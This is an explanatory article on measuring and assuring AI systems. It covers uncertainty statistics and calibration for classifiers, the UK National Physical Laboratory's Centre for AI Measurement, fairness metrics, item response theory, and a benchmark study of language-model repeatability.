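More training scans would improve the parameter estimates, but they would not help distinguish two conditions that look identical on MRI. That would take another kind of information, such as a blood test.

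Suppose the classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.7 for healthy, 0.2 for mild impairment and 0.1 for Alzheimer's. The answer is "healthy", with a confidence of 0.7. To express the uncertainty as one number, machine-learning researchers usually calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Three equal probabilities would give the maximum entropy, ln 3 = 1.10 nats. Dividing the entropy for this patient, 0.80 nats, by that maximum gives an uncertainty of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

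Bilson and colleagues require any such statistic to be zero when one class has probability 1, and greatest when all classes are equally probable. The table applies five of the statistics that meet these requirements to this patient and to two of the paper's examples, each with six classes. In the formulas, p_max is the largest probability.

| Statistic | Formula | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 and five of 0.1 | 0.5, 0.46 and four of 0.01 |
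|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Wilcox's variation ratio | 1 − (K p_max − 1)/(K − 1) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation from the mode | 1 − √[Σ(p_max − pₖ)²/(K − 1)] | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Index of qualitative variation (IQV) | K(1 − Σ pₖ²)/(K − 1) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | 1 − √(1 − IQV) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

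The same patient scores anything from 0.44 to 0.73 depending on the statistic, so a figure is meaningless without the statistic's name. The six-class examples are more troubling. The top class has a probability of 0.5 in both, but in the first it is five times as probable as any other class, while in the second it is nearly tied with one. By entropy, the first is much more uncertain because the remaining probability is spread more widely, yet a doctor choosing between two treatments might well find the second case harder.

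Entropy also does not depend on any order among the classes, though the brain-scan labels arguably have one, from healthy to severely ill. Swapping the patient's last two probabilities would double the predicted probability of Alzheimer's but leave the entropy at 0.80 nats.

For these reasons it is safer to report all the probabilities, and Bilson and colleagues recommend using the full set whenever a classification feeds into a further calculation. If class k leads to a quantity z with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², then

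E[z] = Σ pₖμₖ

Var(z) = Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − E[z])²

Suppose a satellite map gives a plot of land a probability of 0.7 for forest, 0.2 for grassland and 0.1 for cropland, and that the plot would store 100, 20 or 10 tonnes of carbon respectively. The expected amount is 75 tonnes. Even if the three carbon figures are exact, the standard uncertainty is 38 tonnes. An analyst who kept only the label "forest" would report 100 tonnes and no uncertainty from the classification.

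### Land cover and heart rhythm

Bilson and colleagues tried the framework on two real problems. One was to classify land in a 20 km square in Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement, using satellite measurements of reflected light. They trained the model on 10% of the selected pixels, using images from 2020, and tested it on the other 90%, using images from 2020 and then from 2021. They used 25 simulated versions of each pixel's measurements to represent uncertainty about atmospheric haze.

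The other problem was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from 25-second recordings by an optical pulse sensor like those in wearable devices. The team trained a neural network on data from 110 patients and tested it on data from 24 others. They estimated the uncertainty in the network's parameters with Monte Carlo dropout, which does not account for uncertainty about the choice of model and does not explicitly include measurement error in the pulse signal.

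The team scored the probabilities as well as the labels. Cross-entropy is based on −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. For the invented patient, −ln p would be 0.36 if the patient was healthy and 2.30 if they had Alzheimer's. The Brier score uses squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer. The table gives both scores on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always using how common each class is as its probability.

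| | Land cover, 2020 | Land cover, 2021 | Atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.2% | 5.7% | 20.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Brier score | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The land-cover results probably overstate how well the classifier performs. The team took its labels from existing maps and kept only pixels that had not changed for three years and that another classifier had labelled with more than 95% probability. These pixels made up 4.7% of the area and were presumably among the easiest to classify. The heart-rhythm test was harder because it used new patients, although 24 people is a small sample, however many recordings each one supplies.

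Bilson, McCrory and Pustogvar (2025) describe the land-cover model in more detail in *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models*. They consider it more trustworthy than popular alternatives such as random forests and neural networks, partly because its probabilities remain reliable across different datasets. That reliability must be relative to the alternatives, since the cross-entropy rose sevenfold in a year.

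### Checking the stated probabilities

All the uncertainty statistics depend on the classifier's own probabilities, so if those are wrong, the entropy is wrong too. The land-cover model made almost five times as many errors in 2021 as in 2020, yet its statistics still indicated high certainty. Cross-entropy rose even faster than the error rate, which suggests that the model gave very high probabilities to some wrong classes.

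Probability calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a classifier gives and how often it is right. Levene, in *Uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, compares a stated uncertainty to the percentage in a rain forecast. Checking a 70% forecast means collecting many days with that forecast and counting how often it rained, because one dry day cannot show that the forecast was wrong. Checking a classifier works the same way, using labelled cases that were not in its training data.

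Suppose the brain-scan classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.7 in each of 200 cases, and 110 of the answers are correct. That is 55%, so the stated confidence is 15 percentage points too high. If the cases are independent, the standard uncertainty of the observed proportion is √(0.55 × 0.45/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a 15-point gap. With 11 correct answers out of 20, the standard uncertainty would be 11 points, and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance.

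A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 10% of patients had Alzheimer's, a program that gave every patient a probability of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor could not use it to distinguish patients who had the disease from those who did not. Testers therefore have to check calibration alongside measures such as recall.

The result of a check on one population may also not hold for another, even if the scanner stays the same. Suppose half the patients at a memory clinic have Alzheimer's, and 70% of those to whom the classifier gives a probability of 0.7 have it. People with the disease are then 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely as others to receive that score. If a screening programme uses the same classifier on a population where 10% have the disease, the odds that someone with a score of 0.7 has it become 2.33 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.26, which is a probability of about 21%.

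A tester who knows how common the disease is in the new population can correct for this. Differences between scanners are harder to correct. The University of St.Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) describes a test of a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from three devices. With the same threshold for all three, the system performed notably worse than the usual reading by two people. Setting a separate threshold for each device helped, but performance on one device remained poor. A new threshold changes how many images a system flags but doesn't improve its ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

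Mackenzie and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test an AI system when they install it and to monitor it for as long as they use it. They think that after a change to a scanner, hospitals may need to stop using the AI until somebody has confirmed that it still works.

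## The Centre for AI Measurement and AI assurance

A hospital that stops using an AI system after a scanner upgrade has to decide when to start again. New test results can inform the decision, but someone must still judge whether they justify relying on the system for that hospital's patients. AI assurance is meant to support that judgement. The UK government has commissioned NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement, which will improve the evidence used to make it.

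### From test results to assurance

*How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), describes how testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, and assurance provides confidence. For the brain-scan classifier, a recall of 80% is evidence. An evaluator would ask whether the test patients resembled the clinic's own, and whether missing one case in five is acceptable when a doctor also reads every scan. Assurance presents the answers to people who did not run the tests, such as a hospital manager or a regulator.

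When NPL announced the Centre in January 2026, it described assurance as identifying and mitigating risks before they affect businesses or the public, and said that metrology would underpin it. Metrology contributes most at the start of the assurance process, by defining what a test measures and how uncertain the result is. It cannot determine how high recall has to be. Similarly, regulations set the permitted error for shop scales, and NPL's standards only allow an inspector to measure a scale's actual error.

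Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain where NPL thinks measurement belongs in the building of an AI system. Their report, MS 57, has three layers:

- **Risk analysis** produces a risk register, a controlled list of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
- **Software engineering** produces the AI system, with testing at every stage of design, development and deployment.
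- **Measurement** applies metrics for the properties that matter in this use, and the system has to satisfy them before anyone can call it trustworthy.

Developers can move between layers in either direction. A risk register for the brain-scan classifier might include missed Alzheimer's in women over 75. The corresponding metric would be recall for that group, and if recall were poor, the developers would return to the engineering layer. They would add a new entry to the register if the scanner were upgraded.

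MS 57 also explains why ordinary software tests are insufficient. A program that sorts numbers has a bug if it puts one in the wrong place, but a classifier can get some cases wrong and still be good enough, so testers need other methods. In metamorphic testing, for example, they change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as rotating an image, and check whether the answer changes. This works even if nobody knows the correct answer.

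Levene and colleagues expect NPL to innovate most in the measurement layer, which is also the least settled. They find no consensus on how to measure explainability, and they say the definition of fairness is disputed. Their suggested privacy score depends on factors such as legal compliance and documentation, so it is closer to an audit checklist than to a measurement. They also leave uncertainty aside, assuming that the AI system already evaluates it. As of April 2024, they had not tried the life cycle on a real case.

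### Measuring outcomes instead of models

NPL's meeting at Bushy House on 21 and 22 October 2025 brought together people from government, industry and universities. Its report appeared in March 2026, and Hoffmann lists the five principles it proposes for AI assurance:

- communication, education and standards that people in different professions can use
- assurance that depends on the system's purpose and on the consequences of failure
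- metrics for whole systems and their outcomes
- transparency, explainability and accountability
- evaluation throughout a system's life, with traceability and feedback, and not only before adoption

The principle about outcomes would change NPL's work the most, because it means measuring real-world effects instead of models. Suppose the brain-scan classifier finds 80 of 100 people with Alzheimer's, and a doctor working alone finds 75. If the clinic follows up every case that either one flags, it will find at least 80, and as many as 100 if the doctor catches the 20 that the classifier misses. If the doctor can overrule the classifier and sometimes rejects a correct diagnosis, the clinic could find fewer than 80. The classifier's recall is therefore not enough to predict how many cases the clinic will find.

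Only a trial in the clinic would settle the matter, and its result would be harder to reproduce than that of a laboratory test because doctors at another clinic may trust the classifier more or less. Outcome measures are therefore more relevant to a decision about using AI, but they allow less of the control over conditions that makes metrology reliable.

### The contract, the call for evidence and the launch

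The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the Centre. According to the contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030, which is about £2.6 million a year. It gives NPL four tasks:

- set up a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of new tools for testing and evaluating AI
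- run a research programme on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable AI systems
- help industry to develop, validate and verify new products and services for AI assurance
- coordinate the sharing of knowledge within the assurance sector, with measurement scientists and with international partners

DSIT awarded the contract directly to NPL, citing an absence of competition for technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives. The award shows that the department considers NPL's expertise distinctive, but the department did not test that view against rival proposals. The performance targets in the notice include at least three research outputs a year. NPL could meet these targets without showing that its methods find faults that other testers miss.

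In early September 2026, five months into the contract, NPL opened a call for evidence that closed on 9 October. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, says the answers would help decide which testing problems the Centre tackles first. The questionnaire asked developers, buyers, regulators and others what they could not yet test, what prevented them from testing it and where public support would help. It focused on technical methods and infrastructure. Crick urged people to describe decisions that depend on something they cannot currently verify.

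NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November 2026 in Teddington. The programme, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, names Hoffmann as the Centre's head. In it, NPL promises methods for defining what a test measures, quantifying uncertainty and producing reliable evidence of performance in practice. Two short talks were to cover "AI measurement protocols", one on moving from frameworks to protocols and one on protocols in action. A protocol would turn a principle such as fairness into a written procedure that different laboratories could follow. The programme gives only the talks' titles, so it provides no evidence that such procedures work.

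### What a fairness score could be traceable to

The thermocouple's correction traces back to the melting point of copper. Fairness and safety have no SI unit and no comparable physical reference. In the school example, where an automated system admitted 60% of boys and 45% of girls, anyone with the records can confirm the 15-percentage-point gap, but no reference standard can establish that equal admission rates are the right measure of fairness.

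Levene and colleagues describe two measures that can conflict. Disparate impact compares harm between groups, while disparate treatment occurs when people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex, get different decisions. Suppose a bank's model ignores sex but rejects anyone who has taken a career break. A man and a woman with identical records would get the same decision, but the model may reject far more women. One laboratory could correctly report no disparate treatment while another correctly reported a large disparate impact, and better calibration would not resolve the disagreement.

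Even a result in SI units can leave this problem unsolved. MS 57 cites a study of automatic parking that used the distance at which drivers intervened as a measure of trust, with a shorter distance indicating more trust. A laboratory could make the distance traceable to the metre, but that would not establish that it represents trust. Drivers might also trust a system that parks badly.

NPL partly answers this in its position paper, which offers "traceable, scientifically proven and, ideally, internationally agreed methodologies". The reference would then be an agreed method instead of a unit, as it already is for some quantum devices and advanced materials. For fairness, a standards body would first have to agree on a definition for the use in question, and measurement specialists have no special authority over that choice.

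Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from outside NPL. He divides an AI system into five layers. At the lowest layer, the hardware, engineers measure voltage and energy use, which they can trace fairly directly to SI units. At the top are properties such as alignment with human values, which testers have to infer from patterns of behaviour, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. Perrier therefore wants to combine metrology with psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

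One psychometric method he suggests is item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the ability and b the difficulty. A system with an ability of 2 would have a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1, and a 27% chance with a question of difficulty 3. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius.

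This suggests a substitute for physical references. If a laboratory had established the difficulty of each question in a large bank, other laboratories could test systems on different questions from the bank and still place them on the same scale. The questions would serve the same purpose as an inspector's weights. But a 1 kg weight has the same mass on every balance, whereas a question may be easy for one AI system and hard for another. Perrier warns that a single scale for capability may not exist, because one system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

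### Repeatability in highly capable systems

NPL's published methods for evaluating uncertainty mostly concern classifiers and models that predict a number, while the contract emphasises highly capable systems. A classifier with three possible diagnoses can give a probability for each, but a language model summarising a patient's history could write countless acceptable summaries, so a tester has no fixed list of answers to assign probabilities to. MS 57 discusses generative AI briefly, mostly as a source of deepfakes and false news. It raises the idea of making truthfulness a principle of trustworthy AI but offers no metric for it.

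The metrologist's habit of repeating a measurement carries over more easily. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The team, all from Google, put every question to every model six times and used the results to calculate the probability of success under stricter and stricter requirements. These are the results for the top five models:

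| Model | One try is correct | Four tries at the same question are all correct | Four tries at each of four related questions are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%, although every model scored at least 95% on single tries. Most of the drop comes from requiring success on all four related questions, and little comes from repeating the same question. If failures on the four questions were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would score 0.938⁴ = 77%, close to its actual 80.5%. A model that failed one question therefore usually got its near-copies right.

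In metrological terms, these models have good repeatability, because they mostly give equally good answers when the conditions are identical. The variants are closer to a test of reproducibility, though the match is loose because a variant may have a different correct answer. A buyer who tried only one version of a question, even many times, would not learn how the model handles a slightly different one. This matters for automated work, where a model may process thousands of similar documents without anyone checking each result.

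Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable the models are in ordinary use. The figure also depends on group size. With eight related questions instead of four, and independent failures, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 60% without being any less reliable. The 86% also does not show that people are more consistent. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody asked them to repeat the test.

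The study also shows that a measurement protocol for such models would have to fix many conditions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score in the last column fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it was set to reason less before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% when refusals to answer counted as failures and 67.4% when they did not. A laboratory that omitted either condition from its report could not expect another laboratory to get the same result.

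The grader, like any measuring instrument, needs checking too. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to mark the answers, and a second model from another company to review those marked wrong. The second model flagged only about 3% of these as possibly right. The 95% confidence intervals are a larger concern. In the last column, they extend 4 to 6 percentage points either side of the top five models' scores. The intervals for second to fifth place overlap heavily, so the order of these four models could easily be due to chance.

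The results give mixed support to the idea of using calibrated questions as references. Models tended to fail the same questions. Where at least three models failed within a group, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. This suggests that difficulty is partly a property of the question. But GPT-6 Luna scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on reasoning and language (52% against 17%) and lower on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (30% against 47%). This reversal is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap slightly in the first comparison and more in the second, but it matches the pattern Perrier warned about.

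Human performance would be a poor guide to how difficult a question is for AI systems. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. A laboratory would therefore have to calibrate its questions on AI systems and check the calibration as new systems appeared.

### What NPL can take on

NPL admits in its position paper that scientific rigour can make metrology institutes slow, and that they lack the money and staff of large technology companies. It thinks competing with those companies would be unwise. AI developers move fast. Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after the team finished collecting its questions in late July 2026, and the paper appeared in November.

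The position paper also says that ongoing conformity assessment (repeatedly checking that a system still meets its requirements) is probably outside the institutes' remit. NPL would leave it to regulators or dedicated organisations that know the relevant field. Yet the paper also promises testing and evaluation services, including an on-demand service for specific aspects of AI systems.

These plans are compatible if NPL tests particular properties on request and others monitor systems in use. Shop scales are already regulated this way, with NPL maintaining the national standards and local inspectors visiting the shops. The contract's task of helping industry develop assurance products fits this division, since assurance companies could do the routine testing with methods NPL had validated.

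The arrangement suits AI systems less well than scales, because a developer can replace the model behind a product at any time. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions, but by the time they ran the final tests, Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to its successor. A certificate for the old model would not have applied to the new one. The Bushy House principles include continuous assurance for systems in use, which NPL's proposed services would provide only if someone else repeated the tests often enough.

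Outside testers also need access. *One year on*, by the technology trade association techUK, lists information sharing between developers and assurance providers among the unresolved issues. Perrier notes that testers of a proprietary system may see only its outputs. They could still run a test like Humanity's First Exam, but not examine the training data, where NPL's case for traceability is strongest.

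NPL accepts that most metrology institutes are unlikely to have expertise in the social effects of AI and should find partners. The launch programme included Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. His background is in philosophy and cognitive science, and he founded a software platform for building assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect evidence to a claim about a system. Such partners would have to join before testing starts, because the chosen definition of fairness or of a worthwhile outcome determines what NPL would measure.

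NPL's independence is a stronger argument for its role than its speed or size. Google's researchers wrote the questions for Humanity's First Exam, tested their own company's models alongside its rivals', and used a Google model to mark the answers. An OpenAI model came first, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But outsiders can inspect only about a fifth of the questions, because the rest are kept private to prevent developers from training on them. A public laboratory with no model in the ranking could keep such questions private and run the test itself.
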